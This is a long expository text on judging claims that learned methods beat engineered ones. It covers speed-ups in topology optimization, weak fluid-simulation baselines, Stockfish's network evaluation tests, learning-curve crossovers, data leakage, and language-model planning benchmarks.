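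OAT also benefited from a limit on material that Yang and Wang added after seeing the results. Before scoring a design, OAT's evaluator rounds each partly filled cell to solid or empty, which can add material and make the part stiffer. Yang and Wang had planned to compare stiffness alone, and on that basis OAT was only 1.72 times faster. Adding the limit raised the figure to 3.47.

Both figures come from only five problems. Under the stricter rule, the classical code failed to match OAT on two of them within 150 rounds, so the median, 3.47, is the largest of the three speed-ups that Yang and Wang could measure. When they added a set of 25 problems, OAT's speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 across the two sets and the two rules. On a coarser grid of 64 by 64 cells, OAT was slower than the classical code on a graphics processor but nearly twice as fast as classical code on an ordinary CPU. OAT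 therefore seems to have a small advantage on the finer grid and no clear advantage on the coarser one.

A second method, HGTO, lost its advantage completely. HGTO represents a design as a neural network and optimizes that network for each new problem. On the two finest grids, it was 4.9 and 10.8 times faster than its authors' classical code, close to the published 4.2 and 9.6. But when Yang and Wang gave the same classical algorithm an efficient solver, HGTO was slower on all six problems, taking 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the classical code to reach the same quality. The efficient solver reduced HGTO's speed-up 20-fold on the finest grid but hardly changed it on the coarsest, so a test on small problems could have missed the weakness of the original baseline.

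Yang and Wang had chosen those two methods because both were easy to test. They also drew a random sample of articles, searched it for every speed claim with public code, and managed to run the code for six. They kept each article's classical algorithm but used a faster solver or processor where they could.

| Method | Published speed-up | Result when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Network that estimates how well a material conducts heat | 2,280 to 24,747 | 3.6 |
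| VoroTO, which designs parts with fine internal structure | 20,775 | Classical code 4.7 times faster |
| Generator that produces a design in one step | About 10,000 | 16,000 to 17,000 |
| Network that predicts some steps of a classical optimizer | 1.16 | 1.145 |
| Network that adds fine detail to a coarse design | 5 to 10 | No comparison, because the classical code was not public |
| Network for three-dimensional repeating structures | 2,400 | No comparison, because the trained model was not public |

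VoroTO had projected the time for the classical method instead of measuring it. The network with the modest advantage of 1.16 kept that advantage, and its paper had compared it with code that already used a fast solver.

The one-step generator also kept its very large advantage, but its designs bent nearly twice as much under load as fully optimized ones. Yang and Wang timed the classical code only until its design was equally stiff, so the comparison was fair at that low standard of stiffness. The classical algorithm still needed more than 4,600 structural analyses for a fairly small problem. A better algorithm might need far fewer, but a test that keeps the algorithm fixed can't show whether one would.

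To see how many published claims have such problems, Yang and Wang used language models to assess 57 articles, 28 of which claimed a speed-up. The models classified 8 of the 28 as comparing designs of unequal quality. Yang and Wang counted 11 themselves, and a model from another company flagged 21 of the 32 articles it classified as speed claims. These counts differ too much to give a reliable rate, though all of them are substantial. For 15 of the 28 claims, the text didn't contain enough information to judge whether the classical solver was efficient.

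The average times in one article imply a 3,913-fold speed-up. On average, the network's designs bent 4.16% more than the reference designs, excluding the 4.12% of outputs that were in disconnected pieces. Anyone designing a safety-critical bracket would care much more about the disconnected pieces than about the speed-up.

### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

McGreivy and Hakim had already found a similar problem in research on fluid flow. A conventional fluid simulator divides space into a grid and calculates the flow in each cell. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers train neural networks to produce an approximate answer faster.

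McGreivy and Hakim judged comparisons between learned and conventional methods by two rules. Researchers must compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and they must use a conventional method that is efficient for the problem. Without the first rule, someone could run the same simulator on a fine grid and then a coarse one and report a speedup of orders of magnitude, even though the method had not changed.

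McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared speeds, including 76 in which the researchers claimed that the learned method won. In 60 of those 76 (79%), the researchers broke at least one rule for fair comparison. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure about an article, they passed it. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

They also repeated ten comparisons with stronger baselines. In a widely cited one, a network was about 1,000 times faster than a simulator using a 64 by 64 grid. A more suitable conventional method needed only a 7 by 7 grid for comparable accuracy, which cut the network's advantage to 7-fold. In another comparison, the network went from 80 times faster to slightly slower, and in a third, from 12 times faster to 35 to 500 times slower. The conventional method outperformed the learned one in seven of the ten repeats.

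McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so that 70% doesn't measure how often learned methods lose across the field. Their search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate models, among other subjects. They found that most of the claims lacked good support, but some may still be true, and learned methods kept an advantage in three of the ten repeats.

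Unpublished losses may bias the evidence further. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles with 60 randomly chosen articles that used a technique known to be slower than conventional simulation. Researchers mentioned relative speed in 80% of the abstracts in the first group and 8% in the second. Someone who counts published wins will therefore overestimate learned methods even if every published comparison is fair.

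### When training pays for itself

A learned method that is faster on each run may still cost more overall. The number of uses needed to recover the cost of data and training is

*N* = (*C*_data + *C*_training) / (*c*_engineered − *c*_learned),

where *C* is a one-off cost and *c* is the cost of a single use at the same quality. If the learned method costs more per use, no number of uses will recover the investment.

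OAT's data and training took 184 days of processor time, or about 15.9 million seconds. At matched quality on the finer grid, OAT saves an average of about 3 seconds per design over the classical code, so it needs about 5.3 million designs to break even. A firm that makes 100 designs a day would take 145 years to reach that number, while a thousand such firms sharing the model would take less than two months. Yang and Wang treat 5.3 million as an upper limit, because they stopped the classical code after 150 rounds even when it had not matched OAT's quality. The calculation also mixes time on two different processors, so it doesn't give the cost in money.

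The saving must be averaged over the problems people will actually solve. On the coarser grid, OAT was slower on three of the five problems but saved so much time on the other two that its average saving was positive. Yang and Wang put its break-even point on that grid at no more than 24.7 million designs.

Both formulas in the literature leave out the cost of building the engineered method. This is reasonable when good code already exists, as it does for topology optimization. Otherwise, experimenters should subtract that building cost from the learned method's one-off cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned method costs $300,000 to develop and 2 cents per use, while an engineered one costs $200,000 in salaries and 5 cents per use. The learned method breaks even after about 3.3 million uses, but leaving out the salaries would put the figure at 10 million.

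Break-even calculations matter less when a deadline is strict. If only the learned method can answer in time to prevent two aircraft from colliding, its value doesn't depend on saving processor time.

### How chess programmers compared hand-written and learned evaluation

DeepMind's first match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, in 2017, shows how hard it is to agree on equal conditions. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI processors, while Stockfish ran on conventional ones. Critics objected that giving each program exactly one minute per move prevented Stockfish from spending more time on difficult moves. They also objected that Stockfish's one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions was too small, and that DeepMind had used an old version of the program.

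In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a longer match with a normal clock and more memory. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, which largely resolved the complaints about settings. But the programs ran on such different processors that equal time still did not mean equal computing power. They also searched for moves differently, so the match could not show how much of AlphaZero's advantage came from its learned judgement of positions. Google and its critics have had a similar dispute about computing power in tests of Google's method for laying out chips.

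Stockfish's developers ran a cleaner test in August 2020. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes a new option to calculate this score with a small neural network instead of hand-written rules. The developers had trained the network on the program's evaluations of millions of positions. Because the network runs efficiently on ordinary processors, they could play the two versions against each other with the same search, hardware and time limit.

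In 60,000 games with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, the version with the network won 24,193 games and lost 8,543. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 63%, an advantage of about 93 Elo rating points, give or take 2. With twice the time and eight processor threads, its advantage over 40,000 games was about 89 points.

Equal time mattered because the network is slower than the rules. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a help page that also covers evaluation, the program typically examines about half as many positions per second when it uses the network. A test that allowed each version the same number of positions would have hidden this slowdown, just as counting polynomial additions hid the computation used by the network in Buchberger's algorithm.

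Those two matches had a fixed number of games. For most changes to the program, the developers use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the limits they use. In the first round, the test compares the hypothesis that a change is worth 0 Elo with the hypothesis that it is worth 2. As games finish, software updates the sum

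*L* = Σ ln[ *P*(result if the change is worth 2) / *P*(result if it is worth 0) ].

*L* rises with results that are more likely if the change helps, and falls with other results. The change passes if *L* reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. At either limit, the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, which keeps the risk of each kind of error to about 5%. A change that passes must then pass again in games with six times as much time, because some changes help only in fast games.

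People often watch an ordinary confidence interval during a test and stop when it first excludes zero. This produces too many false positives, because a lucky streak at any point can end the test. A sequential test uses stopping limits that account for continual checking. It also saves computing time by ending early when the difference is large, and runs longer when the difference is small.

When developers want to remove code, they use limits of −1.75 and 0.25 Elo, so that a change can pass even if it makes the program very slightly weaker. A change that removed one multiplication from the evaluation took about 38,000 fast games and 91,000 slow ones to pass. Most of the games run on volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the statistical check developers use to find machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest. The developers also analyse games in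 pairs, which reduces the number they need.

In 2023 Stockfish's developers removed its hand-written evaluation, which by then it used only in nearly decided positions, where the evaluation's speed made up for its inaccuracy. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their reasoning and the results of three test matches of 100,000 games each. The removal weakened Stockfish by about 2 Elo points, which the developers accepted because they no longer had to maintain roughly a quarter of the program's code.

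According to the help page, the old evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. That gap is a worse measure of the two approaches than the 2020 matches, because the developers stopped improving the rules in 2020 but kept improving the network.

These tests equalized playing time and hardware, but not the resources used in development. For version 19, released in 2026, Stockfish's developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from another chess program, Leela. The hand-written rules had taken years of expert work and many tuning games. Nobody seems to have added up the resources used for either, so the tests show which evaluation plays better on a given computer but not which took fewer resources to develop.

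## Varying the amount of data to find where the methods cross over

Equal hardware and tuning make a comparison fairer, but the result still applies only to the amount of data the learned method trained on. Claims about data-scarce domains depend on how much data is enough, which experimenters can find by training the learned method on several amounts of data and plotting its error against each. This plot is the method's *learning curve*, and the *crossover point* is the amount of data at which one method's curve passes the other's.

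According to Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, researchers often find that such curves roughly follow the formula

error = *c* + *a*·*n*^(−*b*),

where *n* is the number of training examples and *c* is the error floor. The rest of the error starts at a size set by *a* and shrinks at a rate set by *b*.

Suppose that *c* = 0.02, *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5, and that an engineered method errs in 4% of cases regardless of the amount of data. The learned method errs in 6% of cases with 2,500 examples, 4% with 10,000 and 3% with 40,000. A team that tests with 2,500 examples will conclude that engineering is better and a team that tests with 40,000 will conclude the opposite, and each will be right for the amount of data it used.

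If the engineered method's error is *E*, the crossover point is

*n** = (*a* / (*E* − *c*))^(1/*b*).

For an engineered error of 0.04, this gives a crossover at 10,000 examples. For 0.021 it gives 4 million, and the learned method never overtakes an engineered method with an error of 0.02 or less. In a domain that yields 500 usable examples a year, 10,000 examples take 20 years to collect and 4 million take 8,000 years.

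The exponent matters as much as the floor. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much data, or 4 times as much when *b* is 0.5. Viering and Loog cite work by Hestness and colleagues on neural networks for translation, language modelling, images and speech, in which *b* lay between 0.07 and 0.35. With those exponents, the same halving takes between 7 and 20,000 times as much data. Another study they cite found faster rates, with exponents of about 0.3 and 0.7.

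Engineered methods can have learning curves too, because engineers often fit a few adjustable numbers to data. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026), a theoretical paper on predicting when machinery will fail, explains why the curves tend to cross. A simple physical model whose equations are slightly wrong keeps some error however much data it gets, but it needs few examples to set its few adjustable numbers. A flexible model can represent the true behavior but needs many examples to learn it, so the simple model can predict better when there is little data.

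### How the crossover moved in machine translation

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared two kinds of system for translating English into Spanish. A phrase-based system learns likely translations of short phrases and joins them together, using a language model to favour natural word order. A neural system uses a single network to translate the whole sentence. Koehn and Knowles trained both on 1/1024 of a collection of 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, then repeatedly doubled the amount until they used all of it.

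They scored the systems with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human translation of the same text. When trained on about 400,000 words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the neural one 1.6. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words, and with the whole collection it scored 31.1 against 28.4.

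With the smallest sample, the neural system also made errors that a reader might not notice. It turned a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination.

Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, put this crossover above 100 million words rather than at 15 million, probably because they were reading a different line on the same graph. Koehn and Knowles also tested a phrase-based system with an additional language model trained on 2 billion words. The neural system needed much more data to beat that version, and led it by only 31.1 to 30.4 with the whole collection. The crossover therefore depended on whether the phrase-based system could use extra text.

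The crossover point depended even more on tuning. Koehn and Knowles had used the neural system's default settings at every size. Sennrich and Zhang suspected that these settings suited only large collections, so they adapted the settings to small ones. They used German and English transcripts of TED talks, with 3.2 million English words, and halved the collection five times to reach 100,000 words.

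| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural, original settings | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| + newer design and training techniques | 7.20 | 31.93 |
| + smaller vocabulary | 12.10 | not tested |
| + smaller training batches | 12.40 | 31.97 |
| + more words and network units randomly hidden during training | 15.87 | 33.60 |
| + other tuning | 16.57 | 32.80 |

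The smaller vocabulary helped because the system splits words into fragments and must learn each one, and in a small collection many fragments appear too rarely to learn. Hiding words at random makes it harder for the network to memorise its few training sentences.

The neural system was still behind at 3.2 million words with the original settings, but with the new ones it was ahead at every size tested, including 100,000 words. Better settings therefore lowered the crossover by a factor of more than 32 on the same text. Sennrich and Zhang did not find the new crossover, which must lie below 100,000 words if it exists. They also tried the settings on Korean, where the neural system scored higher, 10.37 to 6.57.

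This is a good reason to distrust any published crossover for a learned method that nobody tuned for small data. It doesn't show that learning beats hand-written rules when data are scarce, because the phrase-based system also learned its translations from the text. At 100,000 words, both systems scored about half of what the neural one achieved with the full collection, and a hospital could not rely on either to translate dosage instructions.

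### An engineered and a learned method on the same river

Staudinger, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *How well do process-based and data-driven hydrological models learn*, ran a more direct test by predicting the daily flow of three German rivers, a task closely related to flood warning. Three of their models were engineered, with equations for snowmelt, soil moisture and groundwater, and some adjustable numbers that the researchers fitted to measured flow. The simplest, GR4J, had six such numbers. Four other models learned the relation between weather and flow from data alone. The strongest of these was an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one day to the next.

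The researchers trained every model on ten amounts of data, from 2 days to 3,654 days (ten years), using 30 samples of each size. They then tested the models on four later years and measured how uncertain the true flow remains given the model's prediction.

The three engineered models did better than the LSTM with little data but soon stopped improving, after about 500 days of data on the river Iller. The LSTM kept improving and eventually outperformed all three on the Iller and the Saale. On the Selke, it never matched the two simpler engineered models, even with all ten years of data. Staudinger and colleagues write in their abstract that the LSTM outperforms all the engineered models with more than two to five years of data, but their results for the Selke contradict this.

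Better tuning might have moved these crossovers in either direction. The LSTM had the same size, learning rate and number of training rounds whether it had 2 days of data or 3,654. Sennrich and Zhang corrected the same mistake in translation. The researchers fitted the engineered models by sampling possible settings and keeping good ones, and they acknowledge that a larger sample or a better search might have helped in one case. The results also cover predictions for all days, and only a small share of those days have floods.

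### How often curves cross, and how often they misbehave

Learning curves often cross when learned methods are compared. Viering and Loog cite a study by Perlich and colleagues that compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with decision trees on 36 datasets and found that the curves crossed on 15. Another comparison, between logistic regression and a still simpler method, found crossings on 7 of 15 datasets. More curves might have crossed at sizes larger than those tested. Nobody seems to have made a similar count comparing engineered methods with learned ones.

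An average across datasets can also hide a crossover. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) describes a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons in medicine, which found no overall advantage for machine learning over logistic regression. That could happen if the methods were equally good everywhere, or if machine learning lost on small datasets and won on large ones.

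The formula above also assumes that more data always helps and that each extra example helps less than the one before. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested both assumptions in *LCDB 1.1*, using learning curves for 28 learning algorithms on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves violated one of them by more than chance would explain, almost twice the previous estimate. The test can give false alarms on up to 5% of curves, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

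A few algorithms produced most of the irregular curves. Only 1.5% of the curves for decision trees were irregular, compared with 28% for a basic neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Yan and colleagues used default settings, so tuning might remove some of the irregularities. One way of rescaling the input data removed most of the neural network's irregularities but did little for most other algorithms.

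*A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) describes two ways that error can rise as training data is added. In *peaking*, error rises for a while and then falls again, often when the number of examples is close to the number of measurements in each one. An experimenter who tested only near the peak would underrate the method. In *dipping*, error rises and never returns to its earlier low. This can happen when a method can't represent the true pattern and its training minimises something other than the error that the experimenters score. Dipping matters for safety-critical systems because their developers often train a model to reduce average error but care most about a few dangerous mistakes.

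### Choosing sizes, samples and settings

Experimenters should multiply the amount of data by a constant factor, such as two, rather than add a constant number of examples. In the example above, adding 7,500 examples to 2,500 removes two percentage points of error, while adding 7,500 to a million removes less than a thousandth of a point. But sizes that are too far apart can hide irregularities. The earlier version of Yan and colleagues' database had two sizes per doubling, and the new one has eight.

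Experimenters also need to decide what counts as one example. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* counts each complete history from first use to failure as one. By that count, a standard dataset on jet engines has 100 examples, while the paper estimates that a deep network needs 200 to 400. Some studies of bearings have only six, because the thousands of sensor readings that each bearing may supply all describe a single failure.

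Each size needs more than one sample, because chance differences between samples can move a point on the curve. Sennrich and Zhang repeated their training runs three times but drew only one sample of sentences at each size, so their margins of error leave out the variation between samples. Yan and colleagues used 25 repeats. When the samples come from one limited collection, the largest ones overlap heavily, which makes the results look more stable than they are. For example, all 30 of Staudinger and colleagues' ten-year samples contained the same ten years.

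Viering and Loog recommend retuning a learned method for each amount of data, since the best settings can change. Sennrich and Zhang chose settings for 100,000 words and reused them on the full collection, where their system scored 32.80, compared with 33.60 for an earlier version. The engineered method needs the same tuning effort.

Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues (2026) made most of these choices in a clinical study, *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data*. They took 13 large health datasets and set aside 30% of each as a fixed test set. From the rest they drew samples of up to 23 sizes, each about 1.5 times the one before, and repeated this 100 times. They tuned every model separately, then calculated how many records a model needed for an 80% chance of reaching 85% of the score it achieved with all the data.

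For one common algorithm, the answer was 100 records in a Canadian health survey, 670 in a set of COVID-19 records and 1,410 in a set of hospital discharges. A standard formula designed for regression gave 662,957 for the hospital discharges. So a single rule for what counts as "small data" in medicine would be wrong for many datasets.

But the target, 85% of the full-data model's score, was low. The score was the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. If the full-data model scores 0.80, the target is 0.68, which keeps only 60% of that model's advantage over guessing. The study also tested only learned models, so it shows how to measure a curve but not where an engineered method would cross it.

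A crossover is best reported as a range, because a small uncertainty in the engineered method's error can make the number of examples the learned method needs to match it very uncertain. In the example above, if the engineered error is between 3.8% and 4.2%, the crossover is between about 8,300 and 12,300 examples. If the engineered error is between 2.1% and 2.3%, close to the learned method's floor, the crossover is between about 440,000 and 4 million examples.

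### How far a curve can be extended

When data are scarce, the crossover may lie beyond the largest dataset anyone has. Extending a formula fitted to the measured points may not locate it reliably, because very different formulas can fit the same points.

Suppose experimenters measure the learned method from the earlier example at sizes between 1,000 and 10,000. A curve with no floor,

error = 0.75·*n*^(−0.318),

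matches the true curve at both ends of that range and differs from it by about 0.2 percentage points in the middle. A test set of 1,000 cases can't reveal the difference, since its margin of error there is about 1.4 points. Yet the curve without a floor predicts that the learned method will overtake an engineered method with a 2% error at about 88,000 examples. The true curve never does.

Some formulas give impossible values when *n* is large enough. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), on recognising activities from motion sensors, fits accuracy to *a*·log(*n*) + *b*, which may describe the measured range well but eventually passes 100%. The paper points out that the model trained on all the available data is not an independent check on the fitted curve. A better test is to fit the formula to the smaller sizes only and see whether it predicts the error at the larger ones. This is harder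 when the curves are irregular. Yan and colleagues found that a standard formula's typical error was more than ten times larger on curves that rose than on those that only fell.

Predictions of how much data an algorithm needs can be very inaccurate. Mitsakakis and colleagues took formulas from an earlier study, which estimate this amount from a dataset's characteristics, and applied them to their own 13 datasets. For a dataset of 540,482 intensive-care records, the formula for one algorithm gave an estimate of 1.59 × 10^52 records. They attribute this to the earlier study's very demanding target, 97% of the best score, and its use of untuned models.

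Experimenters can reasonably extend a curve to perhaps twice the largest size they measured, especially if several formulas agree. Beyond that, they should report a range of predictions and say what new measurement would distinguish between them.

The same caution applies to pilot studies, in which a company might try several methods on a little data, drop the worst and collect more data for the others. Yan and colleagues simulated this procedure and found that it picked the best method less often when the learning curves crossed frequently. A learned method dropped after the pilot might have overtaken the leading engineered method with more data.

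### Pretraining as hidden data

All this assumes that experimenters know how much data a learned method was trained on. *Pretraining*, in which a model learns from other data before it is given the task, makes that amount ambiguous.

In river forecasting, the hidden data come from other rivers. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, argue that training on one river is a common mistake, because LSTMs do best with data from many. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) describes a network pretrained on 6,375 river basins and then adapted to local ones. Staudinger and colleagues trained their LSTM from scratch on each river, so their results are little guide to when a pretrained network, which might need much less local data, would outperform the equations.

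Pretraining can also use data generated by an engineered method. *A Foundation Model for Material Fracture Prediction* (2025) compares two networks that predict how materials crack. One was trained only on detailed physical simulations, while the other was first pretrained on examples from a rule-based algorithm, which take less computation to produce. With 5,000 simulations, the network without pretraining did much worse on new cases, but with 50,000 the two performed about equally well. Pretraining reduced the number of simulations the network needed but hardly changed its eventual performance, and some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the rules.

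For tables of data, the hidden examples may be artificial, as they are for TabPFN. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on its third version, describes such models as the strongest on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks, but results on clinical data are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, by 0.842 to 0.828 on diabetes data and 0.901 to 0.885 on heart-disease data, but these leads are smaller than the variation between runs. It lost more clearly on two sets of intensive-care data, by 0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792.

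Comparing results across datasets of different sizes isn't enough to show that pretraining helps most on small ones, because the datasets also differ in other ways. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3's relative advantage over a tree-based method fell by 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in rows across the loan datasets. But the larger datasets also had different numbers of columns and different patterns of default, so the paper gives more weight to an experiment that shrank each dataset while keeping everything else the same.

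The best way to handle pretraining is to vary local data and outside data separately. *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019) did this for American rivers. It tested two learned methods with three, six or nine years of records from five different numbers of river basins. The engineered benchmark always had nine years from each basin. That made it hard to beat, but the comparison can't show how the engineered method would do with only three years. A complete experiment would also shorten the engineered method's records.

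Which curve matters then depends on the claim. A hospital choosing a system only needs to count its own records, since it can use a pretrained model. Someone who claims that learning works with little data should also report how well the model performs without pretraining. If the outside data come from a simulator, as they would for aircraft near-collisions, experimenters should list the simulator among the learned method's resources and let the engineered method use it too. They must also check outside data for leakage, which is difficult when a model was trained on much of the internet.

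## Testing on problems neither method has seen

A comparison can mislead if either method was exposed to the test problems during development, even with equal resources and a full learning curve. Experimenters therefore need *held-out novel problems*, which are absent from the training data and not close variants of anything in it. Problems can be novel in several ways, and success on each kind supports a different claim.

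### Grades of novelty

Blocksworld is a standard test for automated planners in which a robot arm must rearrange stacks of blocks into a goal arrangement, moving one block at a time.

A *new instance* is an unused example from a familiar family of problems, such as an arrangement of 50 blocks that nobody has used before. A method that solves it isn't repeating a stored answer, but may still rely on a procedure specific to that family. A *disguised instance* keeps the structure of a familiar problem but changes its surface, for example by replacing words like "block" and "stack" with random strings. If a method solves the original but not the disguised copy, it was probably relying on the words. A *new family* has different rules, so a procedure for stacking blocks no longer works. Success on new families is the best evidence that a method can plan in general.

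A *problem created after training ended* may belong to any of these grades. The model cannot have trained on that exact problem, but it may closely resemble older ones. A problem can also be new because it is more extreme than anything in the training data, as record-breaking weather is.

Tests without any of these safeguards are hard to interpret. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine language models, all now outdated, on 93 problems from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The two best models each solved 63%, while the planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. Even simple models did well at planning elevator trips, so Goebel and Zips suspected that the training data covered those problems. They could not tell whether the models had worked out their plans by reasoning or remembered them from training.

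### How test information leaks

*Data leakage* occurs when test information reaches a method during its training or tuning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it more broadly, as any link between the inputs and the answer that exists only because of how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Such a link disappears in real use, so the method does worse than its test score suggested.

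Reviews from 17 scientific fields found leakage affecting 294 papers in total. This is a minimum, because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count also doesn't show what share of research has the problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four result from failing to keep training and test data apart: having no separate test set, processing both sets together, choosing input variables by looking at both, and having the same records in both. Another is using an input that reveals the answer, as when one study predicted which patients had high blood pressure partly from whether they took drugs for it.

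The remaining types involve a test set that doesn't match the claim. The test cases may be older than the training cases, so the model has learned from the future. They may be related to the training cases, as when images of the same patient appear in both sets. Or researchers may have chosen them in a biased way, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

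Leakage can make one method look better than another when it isn't. Political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper they reviewed that made this claim. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. The same errors could distort a comparison between learned and engineered methods, although both methods in this case learn from data.

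Engineers can also tune a method to a test by hand. Planning researchers have used Blocksworld and elevator problems for decades, and a developer who keeps a change because it helps on those problems fits the planner to them. A new Blocksworld instance is therefore only partly new for a classical planner too.

### A planning test with fresh problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp took more precautions in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). The 2026 version compares seven language models with three classical planners.

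They started with eight domains from a 2023 international planning competition. A domain is a family of problems that share the same rules and actions. For each domain they generated 45 new tasks, 360 in all, using the competition's range of sizes. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks and needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. In PlanBench, a dataset that researchers often use to test language models, Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps.

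Each model received a formal description of the domain and the task, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A validation program then checked each plan step by step. Plans could be any length, but only valid ones counted.

For baselines, Corrêa and colleagues chose LAMA, a planner common in earlier comparisons, along with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

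Finally, they replaced every name of an action, object or relation with a random string and tested the models again. Planners don't use the meanings of names, so their results did not change.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 245 tasks with ordinary names and 231 with scrambled ones. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names | Did Gemini recognise the scrambled domain? |
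|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
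| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

### Reading the planning results by domain

With ordinary names, Gemini won four domains and lost four, so the overall winner depends on which domains are in the test. Gemini led by 11 tasks overall, but it would trail by 10 without Childsnack and lead by 26 without Rovers.

If the eight domains were a random sample of all planning domains, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 9 tasks per domain in the planner's favour to 12 in Gemini's. Because the difference varies so much between domains, experimenters would need about 65 domains to reduce the margin of error to 3 tasks either way. Adding more tasks to the same eight domains would hardly reduce it.

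The comparison also depends on which planner is the baseline. Scorpion Maidu was the best single planner, but DecStar solved more tasks in Childsnack and Spanner, and LAMA solved more in Rovers. Run in parallel, the three planners would solve at least 253 tasks between them. Gemini might also have solved more with a second attempt. Each planner ran on one processor core, while the models needed vastly more computing power, so the totals do not compare the methods with equal computing resources.

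The scrambled names did not always disguise the problems. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that the model regularly identified four of the domains from their structure alone, but never the other four. For example, it identified a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban.

If Gemini had depended on recognising a domain, scrambling should have hurt it more in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group. It still solved 134 tasks in the unrecognised domains, against Scorpion Maidu's 129, and 97 in the recognised ones, against 105. This is good but not conclusive evidence against simple recall, because a model can use what it has learned about a domain without naming it, and all eight domains were public before Gemini's training. Chance also plays a part, since Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled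 names than with ordinary ones.

Other models relied on names much more. GPT-5 fell from 205 tasks to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed an increasing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems small enough for brute-force search to solve. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all renamed.

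*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) takes such drops to confirm that models succeed through knowledge of the world rather than search. That may well be true of GPT-4.1, but it doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results well, since that model kept 94% of its score when the names no longer meant anything. Scores with scrambled names help to explain how a model succeeds, but scores with ordinary names are the better guide to usefulness, because a factory's planning problem comes with meaningful names.

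Researchers had argued for years that language models cannot plan. The study settles that dispute, since at least one model can now produce long, valid plans for new and disguised problems. But it doesn't establish which approach is better at planning in general, because eight domains are too few. It also required only valid plans, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. The totals count only successes, so they don't distinguish a planner that returns nothing from a model that returns a flawed plan.

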